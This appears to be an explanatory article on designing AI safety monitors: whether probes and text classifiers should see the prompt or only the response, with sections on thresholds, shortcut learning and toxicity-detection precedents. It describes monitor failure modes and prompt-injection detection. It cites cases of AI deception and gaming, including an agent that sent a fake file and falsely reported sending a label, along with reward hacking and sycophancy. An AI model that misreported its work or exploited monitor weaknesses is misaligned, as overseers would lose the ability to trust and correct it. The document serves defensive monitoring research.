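# Should safety monitors see the context, or only the model's response representation?

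## What a safety monitor reads and how it is scored

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores a language model's behaviour as acceptable or not. Developers build monitors to catch answers that would help someone make a weapon, agents that misreport what they did, and lies. Some monitors read the text of the conversation, and others read the numbers the model computes internally while it writes. Either way, the designer has to decide whether the monitor receives the prompt and conversation together with the response, or the response alone.

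A team that wants to train a lie detector needs examples of a model lying, and the easy way to get them is to ask for them. The team writes a system prompt (the standing instruction a developer places before a conversation) telling the model to be a staunch flat-earther, asks whether the Earth is round, and records the false answer. For honest examples, it asks the same question under the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant. All the lies and none of the honest answers then follow a persona prompt, so a classifier could score almost perfectly by recognizing that prompt. It might be useless against a model that lies without one.

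Real datasets come close to this. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected answers in just this way for a study of role-play in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, and they point out that the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly. They add that several earlier lie detectors were trained on data with the same property. Using many different prompts does not remove the problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that induce lying, but the kind of prompt still correlates with the label.

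Many responses mean little without the prompt, so withholding it from the monitor is a flawed remedy. "Yes, that dose is fine" may be good or lethal advice, depending on the question. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a text-based guard model, defines response moderation as asking whether a response is unsafe given the prompt. For agents, the relevant context can span many steps. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to forward an email with a return label for a cabinet. The attachment was unreadable, so the agent wrote a text file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. The final message looks wrong only to someone who compares it with the earlier tool output.

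So the context can be evidence the monitor needs or a clue that gives away the label, and in one dataset it may well be both. Test scores will not distinguish the two if the team built its test data the same way as its training data.

### From tokens to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, called its activation vector. Each layer updates these vectors by first using attention to move information between positions in the text, then using a second component to update each vector separately (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026).

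The *input context* is everything the model received before its response: the system prompt, user messages, earlier turns and tool outputs. The *response representation* is the model's activations at the response tokens.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind is linear, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the standard form. Google DeepMind's team picks one layer near the middle of the model, averages the activation vectors over the tokens, and computes

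s = σ(w · h̄ + b)

Here h̄ is the averaged activation vector and w is a list of weights of the same length. To compute w · h̄, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a score s between 0 and 1. To train the probe, the designer collects labelled examples and adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until bad examples score near 1 and acceptable ones near 0.

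Training fits w to whatever separates the two groups of vectors, which may not be the property the designer has in mind, such as lying. If a persona prompt leaves a clear trace in h̄, the probe can end up measuring that trace.

Averaging is only one way to combine tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that averaged probes do worse on long inputs, because the harmless tokens dilute a short dangerous passage. They instead score each token separately, smooth the scores with a moving average and keep the highest value. Zhang and colleagues keep the highest token score without smoothing. Both Kramár's team and Cunningham's apply their probes to users' prompts. The arithmetic is the same for responses, but a different set of tokens enters h̄, and a designer who wants to leave out the context may be tempted to include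 only the response tokens.

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens, including the prompt, into the activations at response tokens. *PRISM* (2026) sets the task of recovering a prompt's instructions from those activations alone. A monitor is *context-blind* if it can learn about the input context only through the words of the response, so a probe that reads activations at response tokens is not context-blind, even if it reads no others.

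A text classifier, by contrast, is usually a second language model that reads the words and returns a verdict. Because it processes the text itself, deleting the prompt from its input removes all information about the prompt except what the response's wording reveals. Running a second model also adds computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to running costs. They give a figure of roughly 0.1% for a simple probe, which reuses activations the main model has already produced. The probe figure is illustrative because the true costs are confidential.

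A probe needs a labelled training set, whereas a designer can ask a language model to judge a text without giving it any examples. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared the two approaches at OpenAI and found that asking the model is a reasonable baseline, but that probing can beat it by a wide margin given enough training data. Relying on a training set also exposes probes to the flat-earther problem, because accidental patterns in that data end up in w.

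### Thresholds, recall and false alarms

Both kinds of monitor can score a response and raise an alarm when the score is above a chosen *threshold*. *Recall* is the share of bad responses that score above the threshold, and the *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable responses that do.

Suppose a monitor scores nine responses. The four bad ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five acceptable ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The threshold then decides how the monitor performs:

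| Threshold | Bad responses caught | Recall | False alarms | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

AUROC, the most common summary figure, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad response scores above a random acceptable one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs here. The bad responses at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five acceptable ones, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The total is 17 of 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the monitor ranks almost every pair backwards, which can happen when a probe has learned the wrong property.

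AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it can make them look better than they are in practice. Bad behaviour is normally rare. If one response in a thousand is bad, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate raises 9,990 false alarms per million responses and can catch at most 1,000 real cases. Only low false positive rates are much use in practice, and AUROC is a poor guide to performance at those rates. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for false claims in agents' reports, using the activations of an open model as it processed transcripts from Gemini agents. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on harmless turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. To focus on low false positive rates, Cunningham and colleagues use a version of AUROC that covers only rates from 0.1% to 10%, on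 a logarithmic scale.

A threshold also has to be set using some dataset, and it may not give the same false positive rate on new data. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes and text classifiers on the same harmful and harmless responses, setting each threshold on a separate calibration set. When they aimed for a false positive rate of 1%, the rate on the test data was 3.9% for an averaging probe and 0.2% for a text classifier they had trained for the task. When they aimed for 5%, the rates were 19% and 6.2%. A reader could not infer a gap of that size from the AUROCs, which were 0.982 for the probe and 0.995 for the classifier.

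Calibration mistakes can distort published results too. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it changed only the threshold, and the same probe then caught 73.2%.

The number of false alarms a team can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. In many systems, it triggers a slower check by a larger model, so each false alarm adds one more check. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to decide when to run this check. Their system accepts anything that scores below the lower threshold, flags anything above the upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model.

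### Domains, shifts and shortcuts

Each number above describes a monitor on a particular collection of data. A *domain*, or environment, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a dataset, a user population or a type of prompt. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving system that learns to spot pedestrians from images of a few cities and must then work in cities with different weather. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a monitor learned from and the data it is later used on. Kramár's team saw one when probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. In the flat-earther case, the shift would occur when a model first lies under an ordinary system prompt or tells the truth under a strange one.

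Such a shift is dangerous when a classifier relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of birds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by using the background, but it then fails on a landbird standing by a lake. The survey separates correlations that exist in the world, such as this one, from correlations that come from data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

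Persona prompts probably belong under both headings. The team in the opening case created the perfect match between prompt and label, so that match is an artefact. But a model told to play a conspiracy theorist presumably says more false things than one told to be helpful, in deployment too. The prompt would then keep some predictive value outside the training data, though much less than in training. The choice is hard partly because discarding the prompt would remove this modest signal along with the artefact.

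Probes can also rely on shortcuts less conspicuous than a persona. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. For comparison, they built a classifier from seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs. Without using the model's activations or the meaning of the text, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. A probe's high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that it detects injections at all. Testing on held-out conversations doesn't solve the problem, because they have the same regularities of position and length.

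Formatting can have the same effect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test or as real use. The standard probe tracked the prompt's format. It labelled real-use content as a test when the content was formatted like a benchmark, and it missed test content that was worded casually.

### Three meanings of "context"

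Research relevant to the designer's choice treats three different things as context, and a result about one may not hold for another.

Safety monitors most commonly read the input context, which is the prompt and conversation that come before a response. The lie-detection team would either give the monitor this context or withhold it.

Gupta and colleagues use "context" to mean a series of unlabelled examples from the same domain. Their classifier predicts an input's label from that input and earlier ones from the same source, so that it can adapt to a new city, for example. A safety monitor that used context this way would judge a response in light of other recent responses from the same deployment. It wouldn't need to see any prompts, so evidence that this kind of context helps is not an argument for showing the monitor the conversation.

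The third meaning is looser and concerns the computation that produced the response. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that two models with identical behaviour can work very differently inside, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. Some monitors look for such differences. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses examples on which a model is known to behave normally to test whether a new output came from the same internal mechanisms. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reads signals while the model is still writing, and reports that they often reveal attempts to game a task even where the visible text looks harmless. Such monitors have information that no transcript contains, but they still face the problem of the prompt, because the activations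 that record how the model arrived at its answer also record what it was told.

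## Deciding whether the label depends on the context

Before choosing what a monitor reads, its designer has to find out whether the label can change while the response stays the same. To test this, the designer can ask two people whether the behaviour in each response is acceptable, and show the conversation to only one of them. If their labels match across a representative sample, the response alone is enough. A quicker but less reliable check is to show both people only the response. If they disagree, the response is probably missing something, but if they agree, they may have made the same wrong guess about the conversation. For example, almost anyone who saw only "Yes, I completely agree" would label it acceptable, even if it answered a call for violence.

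The same test has an exact form. Let R be the text of the response, C the input context and Y the label. H(Y|R) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the response, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Y|R,C) is what remains after reading both. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

I(Y;C|R) = H(Y|R) − H(Y|R,C)

The information that the context adds about the label, beyond what the response provides, is never negative. It is zero only when the context doesn't change the probability of the label once the response is known, so that even an ideal reader of the response would gain nothing from the context. Researchers can't calculate this information directly for free text because almost every response occurs only once, so they compare how people or classifiers label responses with and without the context.

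Context can help an imperfect reader understand a text without being part of what makes it acceptable. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes giving a model judge a short explanation of regional or recent terms in a request and counting how often the verdict flips. The explanation leaves the correct label unchanged, so the flips are evidence about the judge and don't show that the label depends on context. I(Y;C|R) also describes only a particular dataset. In the flat-earther data, it can be positive merely because the team tied the prompt to the label, which makes the context a shortcut. A positive value is therefore not enough to show that a monitor should see the context.

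### Three groups of behaviour

A monitor can label some behaviour from the response alone. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot telling a user "You're just being a real dummy," which would be rude after almost any earlier message.

Other behaviour is relational, meaning that the label describes how the response relates to something in the context. Examples include agreeing with a user's stated view and contradicting a fact supplied in the prompt. If a summary puts a meeting on Tuesday when the original document has it on Thursday, only someone with that document can detect the error.

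In mixed cases, which are common in technical content, the response alone determines some labels but not others. A script that wipes every disk on a network could be used by an administrator retiring old machines or by an intruder, whereas a soup recipe is harmless whatever the request was.

Whether a label requires the context depends as much on the developer's definition as on the behaviour itself. For example, suppose the system prompt tells a model to play a flat-earther. A developer who counts every false statement as a lie can label the model's answer from its text and some knowledge of the world, but one who makes an exception for role-play also needs the system prompt.

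Sun and colleagues built a dataset of about 11,000 message-reply pairs in which the safety label was meant to depend on the context. Annotators first read each reply alone, and the team kept only those that looked safe. The label then recorded whether the reply was safe as an answer to the message. The team trained classifiers with and without the message and compared them by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

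| Unsafe behaviour | F1, reply only | F1, message and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Offending the user implicitly | 63.0 | 85.2 |
| Ignoring a risk to the user's health | 59.2 | 77.2 |
| Giving medical advice without expertise | 90.9 | 94.5 |
| Agreeing with a toxic message | 80.9 | 94.5 |
| Expressing a biased opinion | 48.6 | 66.0 |
| Overall, including safe replies | 70.6 | 84.0 |

Context helped in every row, but the reply-only scores are surprisingly high for replies that all looked safe to a human reader. Sun and colleagues' labeling method probably explains some of this. They identified medical advice with a classifier that detects phrases offering treatment, and agreement with a classifier that detects expressions of agreement, both of which are visible in the reply. Whether a reply agrees with a toxic message depends on the message, but in this dataset a monitor could do fairly well by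 flagging any agreement.

### When only the match matters

Suppose a user asks a question with two possible answers, A and B, and hints at one of them. The label records whether the model's answer matches the hint, so it is purely relational. This is a simplified version of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Assume the model follows half of the hints toward A and half of the hints toward B.

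| Hint | Response | Match? | Share of data, balanced hints | Share of data, 90% A hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | yes | 25% | 45% |
| A | B | no | 25% | 45% |
| B | A | no | 25% | 5% |
| B | B | yes | 25% | 5% |

With balanced hints, a monitor that sees only the response is right 50% of the time, because half of the A responses follow an A hint and half follow a B hint. A monitor that sees only the hint is also right 50% of the time, but one that sees both can compare them and is right every time. The context alone provides zero bits of information about the label, but it provides one full bit once the response is known. A chance-level score from a prompt-only baseline, which is a classifier given only the context, is therefore not enough reason to leave the context out of the monitor.

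The comparison rule stays 100% accurate however often each hint occurs, but the response-only monitor's 50% accuracy depends on the two hints being equally common. If 90% of the hints are A, then 90% of the A responses are matches and 90% of the B responses are not, so a monitor that flags every A response is right 90% of the time without access to the hints. If users later switch to hinting B 90% of the time, the same monitor is right 10% of the time. Withholding the context leaves the monitor vulnerable to this change, because the comparison rule, the only one that would have stayed accurate, requires the hint.

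A monitor that receives both the hint and the response must also compare them, unless it reads activations in which the language model has already done so. Suppose the monitor instead gives the hint one score and the response another, and flags the case if the sum passes a threshold. Both matching cases, A–A and B–B, would need sums above the threshold, and both mismatches would need sums below it. But the two matches use the same four scores as the two mismatches, so their combined totals are equal and no choice of scores can work.

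### The precedent in toxicity detection

Researchers who build classifiers for online comments faced this choice years ago, and an early result seemed to favour leaving the context out. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two separate groups of crowdworkers label 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion title and the comment being answered. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

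The team then collected 20,000 more comments, half labelled with context and half without, and trained a range of classifiers. It tested them all on labels from annotators who had seen the parent comment. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, or a range if the team trained several versions. BERT is an early language model that developers adapt for classification, and Perspective is Google's toxicity scorer, which normally scores one text at a time.

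| Classifier | Comment only | Comment and parent |
|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | 0.56 | 0.56–0.58 |
| BERT | 0.73–0.76 | 0.73–0.75 |
| BERT trained on 100,000 other comments | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Perspective | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from context and concluded that they had no evidence it helps. They suspected that context-sensitive comments were too rare, and a rough calculation supports this. If context decides 5% of the labels and a classifier without it guesses on those, it loses about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, which is easy to miss. Each test set also held only about 30 toxic comments, because 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic and each test set was a fifth of the data. The gains of three or four points in the last two rows may therefore be real, even though they were not statistically significant.

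A follow-up study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), traced the problem more directly to the rarity of comments whose label depends on context. The team took 10,000 news-site comments that about ten raters each had labelled without seeing the parent comment, and had five new raters label each one with the parent comment shown. They scored each comment by the share of raters who called it toxic. With context, the score stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. Some of these changes must be noise, since different people did the rating. When the team reduced the scores to yes or no, 94.7% of the labels stayed the same.

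Xenos and colleagues then ran Perspective on each comment, with and without the parent attached. Adding the parent made no visible difference over the whole dataset, but it clearly reduced Perspective's error on the small share of comments that the two groups of raters had scored at least 0.2 apart.

Label changes that are rare among all comments may still be common among the ones that matter to a monitor. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) report that, for 9,903 of the same comments, the blind raters called 7.2% toxic and the raters who saw the parent comment called 1.2% toxic. At least five in six of the comments that looked toxic alone lost that label. (This implies slightly more changes than the 5.3% above, perhaps because the two papers treat split votes differently.) The new raters may simply have been more lenient, and in the Wikipedia study context had raised the share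 of toxic comments. Even so, a monitor raises its alarms on responses that look bad, so label changes concentrated among those responses could account for most of its false alarms while barely affecting its overall accuracy.

Later results are mixed, which fits this account. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews studies in which generic context made little difference or hurt performance, and three in which article titles, usernames or earlier comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. Gains can be larger when a comment makes little sense without its context. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) had language models judge 4,500 comments on YouTube and TikTok videos. Adding a two-sentence description of the video raised recall by 12 percentage points on average and F1 by up to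 10 points.

By 2026, few researchers in this field still disputed that labelling requires context. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) call this firmly established in *ToxiREX*, and they had annotators label every Reddit comment within its thread. The 2020 result is still a useful warning about averages, but it gives little reason to expect context-sensitive cases to be rare among an AI assistant's responses, most of which answer a particular request.

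### How labelling decides the matter in advance

All these comparisons depend on what the annotators saw. If they saw only the response, their labels can reflect only the response and their own differences of opinion, so I(Y;C|R) is zero by construction for any behaviour. A designer who trains and tests on such labels will find that context adds little, and may conclude that the behaviour doesn't depend on context when the result comes from how the data was labelled.

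A gain from context can also mislead when the labels are blind. Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Matters* that features of the parent tweet substantially improved the detection of abusive replies in a dataset of 153,144. But the labels came from Perspective, and people checked a sample. If Perspective scored each reply alone, the labels did not take the parent tweet into account. The parent could still help a classifier that reads the reply imperfectly, because hostile messages attract hostile answers. In the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies, according to the blind raters' labels. A monitor that uses this correlation is partly judging the reply by the message it answers.

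A safety label can change a lot when the rater sees the context. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had OpenAI's o3 rate its safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular person. For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same responses fell from about 5, "safe", to about 3, "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, they stayed at 5 or rose to 6. The exact figures depend on one model judge that the team did not validate against human experts, but the drop for vulnerable users appeared for all three models and both subjects.

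This is a mixed behaviour with a further difficulty, because the profile was not in the conversation and the users' questions contained no personal details. A monitor given the full exchange would have had no more information about the user than one given only the response. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question, the gap narrowed but did not close. Before deciding whether to show a monitor the input context, a designer should check that the context contains the information the label depends on.

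Showing annotators the context can also cause errors, because they may label the context instead of the response. In the *Aegis2.0* (2025) safety dataset, the original labels covered whole dialogues. A dialogue can be unsafe because of what the user asked, even if the model refused. The team therefore had three language models label the responses separately and used the majority label, which was especially useful for identifying refusals. A monitor trained on the dialogue labels could have learned to flag harmful requests regardless of the response.

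Showing a model judge the context also doesn't make it judge like an informed human. Yue and Vance found that language models mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Among comments that crowd raters called harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Deeper replies address people more often, so Haiku's labels wrongly showed toxicity rising as threads get deeper. Showing Haiku the parent comment increased this error from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of depth, even though the parent might have revealed that the "you" was part of an ordinary reply.

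Hiding the context from a judge can prevent the context from biasing its labels. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied how system prompts change a model's behaviour. They gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts and used a small Llama model as a judge to sort the responses into six kinds of behaviour, including compliance, refusal and asking for clarification. The judge read only the response, because seeing a system prompt that told the model to refuse might have made the judge more likely to label the response a refusal.

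This limited what the study could measure. Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded or merged categories that required knowing the user's intent or other outside context. They also acknowledge that their labels can't establish whether a response was correct when that depends on the request. If a model says it is following its higher-priority instructions but follows the wrong ones, the judge would still record that it respected the priority. For the same reason, a blind judge could label every answer in the hint example as A or B, but not as a match.

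In their human check, one person labelled 105 responses, also without the prompts, and agreed with the automated label on 72 of them (68.6%). Most of the disagreements involved "safe help", where a model limits a risky request but offers an alternative. The two agreed on only 5 of the 27 responses the person gave that label, compared with 67 of the 74 the person labelled as compliance, refusal or clarification. Inconsistent use of the definitions caused many of the "safe help" disagreements. In three cases, though, the model had rejected a harmful premise and explained the facts, and the original request would have helped to show whether that was a direct answer or a redirection. Because neither the person nor the automated judge saw the prompts, even perfect agreement would not have shown that their labels matched those made with the prompts.

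The choice of labels reflects a disagreement about what they measure. One view is that each response has a true label, which context helps annotators find. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that context is part of toxicity itself. For example, they count an abusive message in Chinese as low in toxicity if the recipient can't read it, because it causes no distress. On this view, labels made without context measure something different from labels made with it, rather than the same thing with more noise. The argument is persuasive for relational behaviour, where there is nothing to label until the context is known. It is less helpful for a monitor that has to act before anyone has reacted, and a developer may reasonably want to flag the Chinese message anyway.

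A designer can settle much of this by having two separate groups label a few hundred responses, one with the context and one without. A second group without the context would show how many labels change by chance. The designer should also count the changes separately among responses that either group calls bad, for the reason the news comments illustrate. Annotators also need a reason to read the context. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed annotators more of the preceding discussion, the annotators tended to ignore it, so the team added a question asking them to compare the parent comment's toxicity with the reply's. If context-sensitive cases are rare, a classifier can help find more. Xenos and colleagues trained one to predict which comments people would judge differently in context. Of the 250 comments it ranked highest, 39.6% were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 chosen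 at random.

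## Choosing the text, tokens and activations the monitor gets

"Leaving out the context" can mean deleting the prompt from a text classifier's input, dropping the prompt tokens from a probe's average, or running the response through the model again on its own. Dropping the prompt tokens from the average doesn't remove all information about the context from the probe's input.

The table lists the main options. A "pass" means running a model over text that already exists, which is cheaper than generating new text.

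| What the monitor gets | What it can know about the context | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text only | All of the text, but nothing about the response | A second model reads the prompt, and can start before the response exists |
| Response text only | Only what the response's wording reveals | A second model reads the response |
| Both texts | All of the text | A second model reads the whole exchange |
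| Activations at the last prompt token | Potentially the whole prompt, but the response only as far as the prompt predicts it | Almost none |
| Activations at the response tokens | Potentially the whole prompt | Almost none |
| Response re-encoded without its prompt | Only what the response's wording reveals | One more pass over the response |
| Difference between activations before and after new material | Potentially everything, though subtraction weakens what the two readings share | Up to two more passes |
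| Follow-up question put to the model | Potentially everything the model received | Between a few dozen extra tokens and a second pass over the exchange |

The compute a monitor needs depends mainly on its size. A linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, and the largest probe in the same comparison has about 1.4 million. The general-purpose judges in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, have 7 to 8 billion parameters and run once for every tool output an agent reads.

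Giving a text monitor more context can also make it worse. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that giving a small injection classifier the user's request along with the tool output raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91, but lowered the share of injections it caught at a 1% false positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. On clean tool outputs from a second benchmark, the classifier's false positive rate rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. The larger judges, which also saw the request, caught 54% to 78% of injections at a 1% false positive rate.

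The context may also contain text that an attacker wrote. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a judge model called Jev on a game in which attackers try to make a model say "access granted" without giving it the right code. The label depends on both the input and the response, because saying those words is a failure only if the input was not the code. Without the input, Jev ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.953, but it scored most failures below the threshold, and its F1 was 9.5 out of 100. Showing it the input raised F1 to 71.6 but lowered AUROC by 0.038. The paper attributes the drop in AUROC to the attackers' text influencing Jev.

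### How the prompt gets into the response tokens

Suppose a model has answered a question about the Earth's shape under the flat-earther prompt, and a probe reads only the full stop that ends the answer. The full stop is the same token under any prompt, but its activation vector changes with the prompt.

At each layer, the model multiplies every token's current vector by learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the token at position t, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including t, and turns the results into weights:

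a(t,j) = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_t · k_i / √d), summing over i ≤ t

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The model then computes the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ a(t,j) v_j, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the token's own vector. Each layer has many of these attention heads, each with its own matrices.

For example, suppose the full stop's attention scores are 2 for "flat-earther", 1 for "Earth" and 0 for itself, and ignore the other tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If one entry of the value vector is 1 for words that assign a persona and 0 for other words, the head adds 0.67 to the matching entry at the full stop. Under an ordinary system prompt, it would add 0. A probe trained on lies from the flat-earther prompt and honest answers from the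 ordinary one could separate them using this entry alone.

Later layers repeat the process on vectors that already contain such mixtures, so a response token can receive information about the prompt without attending to it directly. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) measured this relay in DeepSeek V3, a large open model, by inserting meaningless filler tokens between a question and its answer. The answer position's attention to the question peaked at 15.8% without the filler. Adding filler reduced it to 3–4% at the same layer, while 13–18% went to the filler tokens, which had themselves attended to the question. Another 70–90% went to the system prompt and worked examples, although a large attention weight doesn't necessarily transfer much useful information.

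In principle, the response's activations retain almost all the information in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that for standard models with randomly initialized weights, two different texts produce different vectors at their last tokens with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same vector. The result also applies to response tokens, because each is the last token of the text up to that point. The proof allows exceptions, such as quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory.

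Even with this guarantee, a small probe may not be able to read everything in the prompt, because two vectors can differ too slightly, or in too complex a way, for a linear probe to use the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues' method for reconstructing a text exactly also needs the vectors at every position, including those of the prompt. The designer therefore has to measure how much a particular probe learns about the context, but nothing in the architecture prevents it from learning a lot.

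### Keeping the prompt out

Response text and a re-encoded response are the only context-blind options in the table. To re-encode a response, the designer runs it through the model again without the prompt and gives the new activations to the probe. This works because the vector at a position in these models depends only on the tokens up to that position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). If those are all response tokens, the vector can contain no information about the prompt beyond what is in the response's words.

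Deleting the prompt from the KV cache, where the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, would not have the same effect as re-encoding the response without the prompt. If the deletion happens after the model has answered, the response's keys and values already reflect the prompt, because the model computed them with the prompt present. A designer who re-encodes should also use the same surrounding template for every response and restart the position numbering for each one, since in some models the position numbers could otherwise reveal the prompt's length.

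Neither option helps when the response reveals what was in the prompt, for instance by beginning "As a proud flat-earther". Re-encoding also changes what the activations represent. When the model reads "Yes, that dose is fine" without the question, it can't represent which dose the answer refers to, so a probe trained on the original activations may not work without retraining.

### Subtracting an earlier reading

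Another way to limit the influence of the context is to measure it and subtract it. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used this to detect instructions hidden in documents that a model reads for a user. They took the activations at the last token twice, once after the user's request alone and once after the request and the document, and trained a linear probe on the difference:

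Δ = h(request + document) − h(request)

If a system prompt shifted both readings by the same amount, the subtraction would remove the shift. A language model is not linear, so the subtraction removes only part of it, and Δ still contains whatever depends on the request and document together. A monitor for hidden instructions needs that information, because an instruction counts as hidden only if the user didn't give it.

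The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models, on test data that included kinds of attack absent from training. In a harder test on one small model, the same questions appeared either as instructions or as part of ordinary prose, such as "you may be wondering". Probes on the two earliest layers tested scored 0.62 and 0.58, while those on the three later layers scored about 0.99. On a private dataset with longer documents, more languages and code, another model's probe scored 0.934, and retraining raised this to 0.989. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is still unclear what the differences capture. A designer could also subtract a reading taken at the end of the prompt from one taken at the end of the response, but would have to test whether that works equally well, because their evidence concerns documents.

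Their main method needs two extra passes, one of them short, because it takes both readings after an added prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. In a preliminary test on one model, probes on individual layers did as well without that prompt, which would let a monitor reuse activations the model has already computed.

### Asking the model a follow-up question

A designer can also add a question after the exchange, such as whether it contains violence, and probe the activations at the end of the question. Tillman and Mossing recommend this method when the extra computation is acceptable. It needed less training data than an ordinary probe and transferred at least as well from English to other languages and from one format to another. They rewrote each conversation as plain text before adding the question, so the model had to process everything again. Putting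 the question last reduces the computation for a team that monitors several behaviours, because all the questions can share one pass over the conversation.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoid the second reading. They add a 29-token instruction to a copy of the KV cache, run the probe and discard the copy, so the instruction can't affect the response. They tested probes for malicious requests on three open models, each time on a dataset left out of training. The instruction to classify the request as malicious or benign raised average AUROC by 0.038 on Llama, 0.032 on Gemma and 0.006 on Qwen, which already scored close to the maximum.

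The question's form mattered more than its meaning. When David and Fomin replaced "malicious" and "benign" with the meaningless labels A and B, the question still produced gains of 0.036 on Llama and 0.027 on Gemma. An off-topic sentence about the ocean produced no gain on Llama and 0.013 on Gemma. Naming the real classes did help at a 1% false positive rate, although that result is noisier. Since a question without a criterion works nearly as well as one that names the classes, the gain is weak evidence that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

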